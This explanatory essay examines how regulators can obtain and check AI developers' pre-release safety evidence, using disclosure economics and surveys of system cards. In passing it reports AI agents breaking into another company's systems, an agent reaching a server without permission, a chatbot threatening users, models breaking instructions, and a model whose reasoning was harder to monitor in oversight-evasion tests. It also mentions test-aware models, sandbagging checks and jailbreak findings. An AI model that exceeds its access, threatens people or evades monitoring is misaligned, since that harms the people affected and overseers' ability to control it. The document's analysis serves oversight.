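# Disclosure of safety evidence before AI model release and regulatory verification of developer claims

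## What developers know before release and what a regulator must find out

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test each new AI model before they release it (make it available outside the company). They try to find out whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, whether it stays within its instructions, and whether a determined user can get past its refusals. Safety evidence includes the results of these tests, records of things that went wrong along the way, and any other facts that bear on how much harm the model could do. The developer, the company that built the model and wants to release it, holds nearly all of this evidence. A regulator, the public body with power to permit, restrict or penalise the release, has to get the evidence from the party that gains most from approval and then find out whether it is true.

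Developers know what data they used in training, what safety problems they found and how the model scored on internal tests, but much of this information never leaves the company. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey with contributions from over 100 experts, lists this gap in knowledge among the main reasons why governments struggle with AI.

### From the end of training to launch

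Imagine a developer that finishes training a model at the start of March and hopes to sell access to it in May.

Some of the evidence predates the finished model because developers save and test snapshots during training. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's blog commentary on that model's documentation, quotes Anthropic's account of one such exercise. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a "helpful-only" snapshot, and had another model check them for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance.

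A helpful-only model is a version of a model that has not been trained to refuse requests. Developers want one for capability tests, which measure what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Running the same test on the finished model checks whether the safeguards hold. Anthropic tested both versions of Claude Opus 5 on whether they could run an influence campaign by themselves. The helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary skill, and the finished version refused the tasks.

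In mid-March the imagined developer's own staff start using the model to write code and run experiments. Some companies now test a model before allowing this kind of internal deployment. OpenAI describes a "blocking alignment evaluation" for GPT-6 Astra, which checks whether the model behaves as intended before any internal use. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview before opening it to wide internal use.

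Suppose a coding agent (a model working by itself with software tools) reaches a server it had no permission to access, and an engineer notices, shuts it down and writes a note. That note may be the most informative page in the developer's safety records, and perhaps thirty people know it exists. Real incidents have been larger. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, and that California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that this was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

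In April the developer adds the rest of its safeguards (further training to refuse, filters that screen requests and answers, and monitoring of suspicious accounts) and tests again. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, someone who tried ten requests drawn at random from that set would get at least one through about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰), unless account monitoring caught them first.

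Safeguard test results apply only to the version of a model that was tested, and a developer can sell several versions. Anthropic released one model in two forms: Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant blocks lifted. A regulator with evidence only on Fable 5 would know little about how Mythos 5 would behave if someone tried to misuse it.

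Red-teaming, which in practice overlaps with everything above, means attacking a system as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. Outsiders can be good at this. Charnock and colleagues recount how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their filters, and the testers found "universal" jailbreaks, which the companies then used to strengthen the filters. When a red team finds nothing, the result is much harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues point out that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or time, and that the result depends on who was on the team and how many rounds of attack they made.

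At launch in May, the developer publishes a system card, the public document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. It may also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for a particular use. Either document may change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and six days later added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

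On launch day, there is hardly any evidence yet of what happens when the public uses the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists evaluations, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies (trials of how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task), and treats how to combine them as an unsolved problem. Laboratory results are a poor substitute for evidence from public use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

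### Evidence that an outsider can check

Economists distinguish verifiable evidence, also called hard evidence, from assertion. The holder of verifiable evidence can hide it but can't fake it, because the receiver can check it. "We tested thoroughly and the model is safe" is an assertion. A test score is also an assertion until someone else can run the same test on the same version of the model.

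| Evidence | Who holds it before launch | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Developer, sometimes a government institute | The helpful-only version, the test tasks and the settings |
| Tests with safeguards on | Developer, sometimes an outside red team | The version customers will get, and freedom to choose the attacks |
| Red-team findings | The team and the developer | Transcripts, to replay a successful attack; for a failure to find one, the team's hours and access |
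| Incidents in training or internal deployment | A few of the developer's staff | Original logs and interviews, since nobody can rerun the event |
| Training data and methods | Developer | Access to the records; repeating the training costs hundreds of millions of dollars |
| The judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable | Developer's management | Its reasoning, which an outsider can dispute but not measure |

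How much of the table can be verified therefore depends on access, which at present mostly requires somebody's permission. ITPro reports that OpenAI has voluntarily agreed to let four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) see whatever model snapshots, source code, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems each assessment requires. Governments can also block access. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then reversed itself in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that voluntary cooperation guarantees the institute neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents.

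### Hidden, never produced, or misleading

A regulator who lacks a piece of evidence may be facing any of three obstacles, and they call for different remedies.

A regulator may lack safety evidence because the developer is hiding it. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes turned aggressive and threatened them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it. Microsoft kept the explanation private because publishing it would not have helped the company's public relations. A disclosure duty, which legally requires developers to hand over the safety evidence they have, directly addresses this obstacle.

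The evidence may also not exist. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine had a result published at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813, though the companies may have tested in private, as China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes. Outsiders can't tell a hidden bad result from a test that nobody ran. This is a problem for the economists' idea of unraveling, in which observers read silence as bad news until almost everyone discloses. A duty to disclose results doesn't make developers run missing tests, and it could make things worse. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that it may deter some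 developers from testing rigorously. The remedy is a testing duty, a legal requirement to run stated tests.

A developer may also hand over evidence that is accurate but misleading. On one of OpenAI's internal benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol went against its instructions or limits in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4%. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor in tests of the model's ability to evade oversight. OpenAI disclosed both findings, but disclosing only the first would have been accurate and still left out the monitoring problem. The choice of test matters as much as the choice of result. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper which argues that refusal rates and single-prompt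 tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because regulators can later hold those reports against them. That seems right for false claims that events will eventually expose, but less so for an internal incident that thirty people know about, because regulators may never learn of it.

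### Who gains and who pays

None of this requires a dishonest developer. Suppose launching in May instead of July is worth $200 million to the company. Suppose too that the May version has a 2% chance of causing $30 billion of damage, that two more months of work would remove the danger, and that the courts would make the company pay $1 billion if the worst happened. The company weighs $200 million against an expected bill of $20 million and launches. The expected damage to everyone is $600 million. (The figures are invented, and they leave out the customers who would have to wait for a useful product. A regulator who ignored those customers would err the other way.)

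Bengio and colleagues describe the same mismatch without quantifying it. They write that many of the harms fall on third parties, liability is uncertain, and a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). Reputation and the threat of lawsuits give firms a reason to be more careful, but the strength of that incentive is hard to measure.

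Developers can also have an interest in overstating risks. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety worries are sincere, but that the big American companies also face cheaper rivals, which strict rules might hurt more. So a regulator can't assume that developers' claims always understate the risks.

### What has to be public

There are two good objections to making developers publish all their safety evidence. Training methods and data are trade secrets, and a rule that exposed them to competitors would meet fierce resistance. Some of the evidence is also dangerous. For example, Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report whether a model can identify the most hazardous and accessible biological agents. A regulator needs to know the result, but publishing a full transcript of the test would help people who want to cause harm.

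They propose instead to sort information by recipient. Details of architecture, computing power and training data would go only to government, while risk assessments, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that also report. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest a public summary for internal deployment, with the sensitive details in a confidential filing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already uses such a filing, called a model report.

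When safety evidence is disclosed confidentially, fewer people can spot a mistake, and much depends on the recipient, who according to Kolt and colleagues needs secure systems, technical competence, legal authority and independence. Confidentiality spares the developer bad publicity, but the developer still has a motive to conceal evidence, because the regulator may decide that the safeguards are inadequate.

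### How far a result should move the regulator

Before seeing any evidence the regulator has some view of how likely the model is to be safe. This is the prior. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change it:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) ÷ P(pass)

Suppose the prior probability that a model is safe is 80%, so that of 100 such models, 80 are safe and 20 are dangerous. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 30% of the time because the test misses some dangers. Then 76 safe models and 6 dangerous ones pass, so the probability that a model which passed is safe is 76/82, or about 93%. Of the 18 that fail, only 4 are safe, so a failure lowers the probability to 22%.

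A developer's assertion that its model is safe tells the regulator nothing new if every developer says the same. If 100 developers all make this claim and 80 of them are right, the regulator's estimate of the probability that any given model is safe remains 80%.

Selective reporting falls in between. If the developer runs three independent versions of the test and reports only the best result, a dangerous model has a 66% chance of producing at least one pass (1 − 0.7³), and a safe one almost always does. The reported pass then raises the regulator's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to only 86%. A pass can also be weak evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. If dangerous models pass 80% of the time as a result, even an honestly reported pass raises the regulator's confidence by less than three percentage points.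 In each case, the regulator needs to know how easily a dangerous model could have produced the same result, and it can't learn that from the score alone.

### The decisions, in order

Evidence alone can't settle whether 93% is good enough. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that developers told British MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that the companies set different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. The committee wants ministers to set the limits. Once someone has set them, the regulator's work runs roughly as follows.

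1. Judge whether developers will disclose enough without a legal duty.
2. Get the missing tests run, and settle who pays for them.
3. Write the duty: which models and which evidence it covers, whether it reaches internal deployment, and what the developer publishes or files in confidence.
4. Set the review window, the time between the filing and the earliest permitted release.
5. Negotiate with a developer who may still be holding something back.
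6. Check the claims, and decide who picks the checker. A panel of experts in California suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire their own, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).
7. Permit the release, attach conditions or refuse it, and penalise concealment that comes to light.

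A regulator can revisit the decision to release a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can still withdraw access. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy and alter them without the developer's knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible, so evidence can help stop one only if it arrives before launch.

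## Whether developers will disclose without being required to

A regulator wouldn't need to require disclosure if developers volunteered their safety evidence. Economists have a well-known argument that they would, even developers with poor results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. A developer seeking permission to release a model is in much the same position.

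### How silence unravels

In this example, every model has a safety score between 0 (certain to cause serious harm) and 1 (harmless), and all scores are equally likely. Every developer wants as many users as possible. The developer knows its model's score and can either prove it or say nothing. The regulator limits how many people may use the model in its first months in proportion to its score, so a model that scores 1 may have 100 million users and a model that scores 0.5 may have 50 million. If the regulator can't see the score, it bases the limit on the average score of the models it might be looking at.

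If all developers stay silent, the regulator expects an average score of 0.5 and allows each of them 50 million users. A developer whose model scores 0.9 could get 90 million by proving it, and every other developer above 0.5 would also gain, so they all disclose. The models below 0.5 that remain undisclosed average 0.25, so the regulator cuts their allowance to 25 million. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by disclosing, and when they do, the average among the silent falls to 0.125. Each round halves the silent group, and after ten rounds fewer than one developer in a thousand is still silent.

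Developers who can follow this reasoning disclose at once, without going through the rounds, and the regulator treats any developer that stays silent as having a score of 0. This is called unraveling, and it doesn't depend on honesty. A developer with a score of 0.1 discloses because the regulator would otherwise assume its model is worse.

The argument needs quite a lot to be true:

- The developer has evidence, and the regulator knows it.
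- Disclosure costs the developer nothing.
- The developer can prove its exact score and can't fake a better one.
- The regulator's response improves with every small rise in the score it expects.
- The developer always wants a more favourable response, and the regulator knows this.
- The evidence is a single item, which the developer shows whole or not at all.
- The regulator reads silence as bad news, and developers expect it to.

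The response to nondisclosure also has to matter to the developer. In a country where nobody can restrict a release, a developer that withholds safety evidence loses only the customers who care about it.

### When disclosure is costly

Besides exposing trade secrets, disclosure can give evidence to people who want to sue, or take staff away from work on the next model. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 how such drawbacks affect unraveling. Suppose disclosure hurts the developer as much as losing 10 million users would, which is equivalent to 0.1 on the safety scale.

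Let x be the score of a developer who is just indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If it discloses, it gets x minus the cost c. If it stays silent, the regulator takes it for an average member of the silent group, whose scores run from 0 to x, so it gets x/2. Setting the two equal gives

x − c = x/2, so x = 2c.

With a disclosure cost of 0.1, developers with the lowest 20% of scores stay silent and the rest disclose. The regulator allows each silent developer 10 million users, which is correct on average because their average score is 0.1. But it can't tell a model that scores 0.01 from one that scores 0.19, and it knows least about the most dangerous models. A confidential filing that cut the cost to 0.05 would shrink the silent group to 10%. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no developer discloses.

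*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that unraveling can still lead to full disclosure when disclosure is costly, if extremely bad outcomes are common enough. As an invented example, suppose a regulator charges each developer a fee equal to the damage it expects the developer's model to do, and disclosure costs $1 billion. Suppose also that, among models that would do more than any given amount of damage, the average is $2 billion above that amount. A developer whose model would do $10 billion of damage pays $11 billion if it discloses. If it stays silent along with every developer whose model is worse, the regulator expects $12 billion of damage and charges it that much. It therefore discloses, and the same reasoning applies to every developer with a worse model.

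AI can have extreme outcomes, but regulators probably can't respond in proportion. The worst a regulator can usually do before launch is refuse the release. It would treat a model that could cause $10 billion of damage the same as one that could cause $100 billion, so the first developer would have no reason to show that its model is less dangerous.

Disclosure costs also differ between developers, and the regulator may not know them, so a developer's silence could mean it has a bad AI model or an unusually valuable trade secret. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted a model in which costs vary and are known only to the company to a sample of managers' earnings forecasts. They found strong support for the model, and also found that managers volunteer a substantial amount of bad news. In Verrecchia's model, which has one fixed cost, companies disclose only the better news. Real companies evidently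 disclose more than that on some subjects, but investors will see the earnings within months anyway, while a dangerous capability might never come to light.

### When the developer may have nothing to show

Ronald Dye's 1985 model drops the assumption that the regulator knows the developer has evidence. Some developers have no test results and can't prove it, so a developer with a bad result can pretend to have none.

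Take 100 developers, of whom 80 hold evidence and 20 don't. The 20 are silent because they have no choice, and their models average 0.5. Of the other 80, those below some threshold t also stay silent. There are 80t of them, with an average score of t/2. The developer at the threshold is indifferent, so t must equal the average of the whole silent group:

t = (20 × 0.5 + 80t × t/2) ÷ (20 + 80t)

The solution is a cutoff score of about 0.31. About 25 developers with scores below it hide their results and look the same as the 20 who have no results, so the regulator allows each of these 45 developers 31 million users. A developer whose model scores 0.05 gets six times as many users as it would if it disclosed. The developers without evidence lose, because their models merit 50 million users on average, and this gives them some reason to run tests if tests are cheap.

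If only half of developers hold evidence, the threshold rises to 0.41, because silence often has an innocent explanation and the regulator can't treat it harshly. A disclosure cost makes the problem worse. Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that combines the two obstacles, and the table includes its solution for a cost of 0.1 when 80% of developers hold evidence.

| Obstacle | Developers with evidence who stay silent | Score the regulator infers from silence |
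|---|---|---|
| None | Only those at 0 | 0 |
| Cost of 0.1 | Below 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 80% hold evidence | Below 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 50% hold evidence | Below 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 80% hold evidence, cost of 0.1 | Below 0.42 | 0.32 |

A regulator might know that a developer has tested its model but not how much. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies this problem using the example of a new hedge fund. The fund trades privately before showing its record to outside investors, who don't know when trading began. The manager can cut off a bad early stretch and present the rest as the whole record, so even a long record may leave out earlier losses. Developers who test snapshots during training could omit bad early results in the same way, since an outsider can't easily see when testing started.

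In Jiang's model, a manager sometimes leaves in early losses that could have been cut from the record. If every manager with a bad record showed nothing, investors would think so poorly of an empty record that a manager with only slightly more losses than gains would do better by showing them. A filing that contains some embarrassing results may look complete, but in this model it can still be missing the worst ones.

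### When the regulator can only say yes or no

So far the regulator has adjusted the number of users to every small change in expected safety, but many real decisions are cruder. Suppose it must either approve or refuse a release, and it approves if the expected score is at least 0.6. If all developers proved their exact scores, it would approve the top 40%.

Developers can do better by being vague. Every developer whose model scores above 0.2 can truthfully prove "at least 0.2", perhaps with a test that any such model would pass. If they all prove only that, the regulator knows just that their scores lie between 0.2 and 1. The average is 0.6, so it approves all of them. Half of the approved models score below 0.6, and the regulator would have refused those if it had seen their exact scores.

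Developers with excellent models have no reason to disclose when the others stay silent. When the number of users rose with the score, a developer that scored 0.9 gained users by showing that its model was better than the others. Under a yes-or-no rule, that developer already has approval, so further proof gains it nothing.

By the same calculation, if approval requires an expected score of s, every developer scoring above 2s − 1 can get it. At a standard of 0.9, developers scoring above 0.8 get approval, and the approved models that the regulator would have refused make up 10% of all models instead of 40%. At a standard of 0.5 or lower, developers don't need to show anything, because the average model meets the standard.

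Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give a parallel example with a buyer who takes a product only if its expected quality is at least 3/4. The seller can sell every product whose quality is above 1/2. They build on a 2025 paper by Titova and Zhang, which showed that when the buyer can only accept or reject, a seller can do as well by withholding information as by committing in advance to its best reporting rule. In Milgrom's original setting, the seller disclosed everything because the buyer could purchase any fraction of the product.

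A safety report that states only that a model did not cross a capability threshold gives a bound instead of a value, like "at least 0.2". How much this conceals depends on who chose the threshold. If the regulator set it at the line between approval and refusal, the report contains everything needed for that decision, although it doesn't show how close the model came. A developer that chooses its own threshold, as companies now do, can make it loose enough for its model to pass and strict enough for the average passing model to look acceptable.

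Even then, full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this model, meaning that no one gains by being the only one to deviate from it. Suppose that the regulator reads "at least 0.2" as exactly 0.2 and refuses. Developers above 0.6 then prove that they are above 0.6, the rest can't, and the regulator's suspicion turns out to be correct. Either vagueness or full disclosure can persist if everyone expects it, so a regulator can gain by announcing early how it will read vague filings. When everyone above 0.2 sends the same vague message, the group only just meets the standard on average. The regulator therefore loses nothing on average by carrying out its threat to refuse them all, although the developers in the better half would object strongly.

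*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) examines whether such a suspicious reading of silence is believable. It rules out any equilibrium that a group could upset by openly announcing a different practice, if everyone in the group would gain and nobody outside it could or would join. In one example, a centrist politician knows whether the left-wing or the right-wing challenger would be better for the voter, and a voter who learns nothing re-elects the centrist. The voter can force the politician to reveal the truth by treating silence as a sign that, say, the left-wing challenger is better. But the politician has the same reason to stay silent in either case, so that reading is arbitrary, and only the equilibrium in which the politician stays silent survives.

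One end of a safety scale is clearly bad, so a regulator has much more reason to be suspicious of silence than the voter does. Interpreting silence is harder if the regulator would impose one restriction for a biological danger, another for a cyber danger, and only a light general condition if it didn't know which danger it faced. A developer would then have the same reason to hide either danger, and the regulator couldn't infer from silence which one was present. A developer that stands to gain from strict rules may also not want the lighter response.

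A middle option, such as release to a limited group, helps less than one might hope. Shishkin and colleagues also consider a buyer who buys nothing below an expected quality of 1/2, a basic product from 1/2 to 3/4, and a more expensive bundle above that. If the basic product earns the seller half as much as the bundle, the seller's best equilibrium leaves only the lowest quarter of qualities unsold, compared with the lowest half under exact disclosure. The seller does this by grouping some poor products (between 0.25 and about 0.31) with the best ones. An ordinary safety test is unlikely to produce a statement like "either rather bad or very good", so this exact pattern is unlikely in practice, but three possible answers are still too few to give every developer a reason to distinguish itself from slightly worse ones.

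### Choosing which results to show

A developer with fifty test results can disclose many of them and still tell a regulator little. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes concealment, which is showing fewer results than the developer could, from selection, which is showing as many as the format allows but picking the best. Unraveling works against concealment because the regulator can see that results are missing and assume the worst about them, whereas selection leaves no visible gap.

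They tested this in a laboratory with 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn held balls marked A, B, C or D; 45% of the balls in the red urn were As, compared with 10% in the yellow one. The sender saw the colour of the urn and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver some of them. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red, on a scale from 0 to 100. Receivers earned more for accurate answers, while senders earned more the higher the receiver's answer, whatever the urn's colour.

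Bayes' rule shows how much selection should matter. If the sender drew one ball and it was an A, the chance that the urn is red is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If the sender drew ten balls and showed the best, which was an A, the chance is only about 60%, because a yellow urn also yields at least one A in 65% of cases. With fifty balls, almost every sender has an A to show, so the receiver learns practically nothing from seeing one.

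Students correctly gave less weight to a single A when the sender had drawn more balls. On average, receivers shown one A put the chance of red at 82% if the sender had drawn one ball and at 64% if the sender had drawn fifty. The estimate for fifty balls should have been close to 50%, or somewhat higher because not every sender picked the best ball.

Each student played 30 rounds in one role with changing partners. The table gives results from the last 15 rounds of the six versions that Farina and colleagues ran. The overestimate is the difference between the receivers' answers and the best possible answers given how senders actually behaved. The last column measures how closely the answers followed the truth, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

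| Balls the sender could show | Balls drawn | Share of permitted balls shown | Average overestimate, in points | Correlation of answers with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 11.7 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 10.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 5.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 12.1 | 0.15 |

When senders had only three balls and could show up to three, they held back about a third of them. When they could choose which three to show from ten or fifty, they almost always showed three, but receivers learned much less from three balls chosen from fifty than from up to three balls out of three.

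A rule that forced senders to show three balls would therefore achieve little in the last version, since senders already show three. Farina and colleagues simulated such a rule for the version with a single ball, where it ought to help most. The correlation stayed at 0.32, or rose to 0.34 if receivers who knew that nobody had withheld a ball interpreted it correctly on average. Letting senders show more balls made a much bigger difference. With ten balls drawn, the correlation was 0.26 when senders could show one and 0.62 when they could show three. This is because a yellow urn often produces at least one A in ten draws but produces three or more only 7% of the time.

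Having more results to choose from can sometimes help the receiver. Senders who could show three balls conveyed slightly more information when they drew ten than when they drew three, though this advantage was gone by fifty draws. Drawing ten helped because three draws from a red urn often look mediocre by chance, while the best three of ten usually look good if the urn is red but not if it is yellow.

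### How people read silence

Experiments have tested the last assumption on the list, that the regulator reads silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew, and asked both sides what they expected of each other. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

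Farina and colleagues' students made the same mistake. In the versions without selection, receivers who saw no ball gave answers 10 to 15 points too high. Receivers who saw everything were 5 points too high in one version and about right in the other. Answers to selected evidence were also too high, mostly by 10 to 12 points, so receivers misread selected good results about as badly as silence. Farina and colleagues can explain both errors by assuming that some receivers take what they see at face value.

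A developer might publish its cybersecurity results and leave out biology. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a laboratory study, compared senders who had one thing to disclose with senders who had two. Those with two disclosed more bad news because they expected receivers to be suspicious if a report omitted one of them, but receivers became no more suspicious. If developers also overestimated regulators' suspicion, they would disclose some evidence they would otherwise withhold, but they could stop once they noticed the mistake.

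In the version with three balls from fifty, 17% of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but avoided showing misleading As when it was yellow. These senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best. They are the main reason senders in general conveyed more than the theory predicts. They are also why a duty to show everything can backfire slightly, since they sometimes conveyed bad news by withholding a misleadingly good ball.

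### From students to companies and regulators

Undergraduates earning about $30 for 75 minutes' work are a poor proxy for a company with a $200 million launch. The deception-averse minority gave up about 14 points a round because of their scruples. Employees with such scruples may not decide what goes into a company's system card, although they can object or leak information. The students also met a new partner every round and had no reputation to protect, whereas companies deal with the same regulator repeatedly, which should make them more careful about selective reporting that might be discovered. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

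Farina and colleagues cite field studies of food nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades, in which companies concealed more than one would expect from unraveling. The information was cheap to disclose, and customers had obvious reasons to want it.

Unlike the students who played receivers, regulators have expert staff, have weeks instead of minutes, and can ask where the missing results are. A specialist will probably notice if a filing has no biology section. So the students' 10-point overestimates shouldn't be treated as a measure of how much regulators would overestimate.

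But the students got better feedback than a regulator would. After every round they learned the colour of the urn and saw all the balls that the sender could have shown, and they were still too optimistic in the second half of the session. A regulator handles few releases and may never learn the true score of any of them. A year without an accident could mean that a model is safe or that it is dangerous and nobody has misused it yet. If people need repeated feedback to become suspicious enough, as Jin and colleagues' results suggest, regulators are badly placed to get it. Developers who know this would then have less to fear from staying silent, and voluntary disclosure would be a weak basis for policy.

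Farina and colleagues also always told the students how many balls the sender had drawn, so that any error would come from misjudging the selection and not from guessing the number wrongly. A regulator that receives three favourable test results usually doesn't know whether the developer ran three tests or fifty, and it can't work out how far to discount the results until it finds out.

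## What developers have disclosed so far

In the simplest model of voluntary disclosure, almost every developer publishes its safety evidence, but in more realistic models many don't, and those with bad results have the most reason to withhold it. Several groups of researchers have studied what AI developers publish in practice, and a series of incidents in 2026 gives some idea of how quickly bad news becomes public.

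### What the safety reports contain

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a regulator needs test results for a model both with and without its safeguards, because either set can mislead by itself. A model that has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses to use them may be safe to offer through the developer's servers, though publishing its weights would be unsafe. A model that doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests may be fine to release if it can't do much harm, but a more capable successor with the same weakness could be dangerous.

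Bowen and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, read the safety reports of six developers, mostly on models from 2024.

| Developer and model | Tests without safeguards | Tests with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Dangerous-capability tests, with no figures for refusals |
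| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | None | A brief test of how often it complied with harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

Only OpenAI reported both. Meta published one sentence of evidence on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In it, Meta said it had found no meaningful help to malicious users, but didn't make clear which version of the model it had tested. Meta also described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although the model refused some of the requests.

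Bowen and colleagues cover six developers, which is a small sample. They describe the reports in prose instead of scoring them, so another reader might judge the borderline cases differently, but OpenAI's report and DeepSeek's differ too much for this to change the comparison between them.

Even when a developer reports a result, outsiders may have no way to check it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, list what an outsider would need to test each of five kinds of safety claim. When a developer claims that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, for example, it typically withholds the prompts and the instructions given to the people who rated the answers. When it claims that a red team found no dangerous help with weapons above some threshold, it almost never publishes the procedure or explains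 the threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the claims that matter most to a release decision are often the hardest to reproduce.

That argument rests on typical examples and other groups' figures. Vishwarupe and colleagues don't count how many reports have each gap, so they can't say how common the gaps are. Their best real case is Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and Britain's AI Security Institute and another outside group published their own evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results that its safety claims depended on. Some of that secrecy is probably justified, and Anthropic's policy is to give external reviewers a private version.

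Surveys that cover more model cards can provide less detail about each one. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, while about 65% mentioned a safety evaluation, often superficially. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) measured how often cards for open-weight models use safety-related words. The frequency depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity or technical features. Meta and Google used such words often, and Alibaba's Qwen team used them less.

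Word counts can overstate disclosure, though, because they include boilerplate. The same study found that many safety sections warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying how anyone tested it or what went wrong. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting tests, warns that developers could misuse its completeness scores in a similar way. A high score would show only that a developer had documented its tests, not that the tests were good.

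### Transparency scores

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame reported on it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public about their flagship models, from the sources of training data to the effects on the economy. The researchers asked the companies to submit reports. For the six that didn't, they collected the information themselves, using AI agents to search and checking the results by hand.

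The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, points out that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. The 2025 sample also added some secretive companies. In 2024, every company submitted its own report, which raised scores a lot because companies used the reports to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

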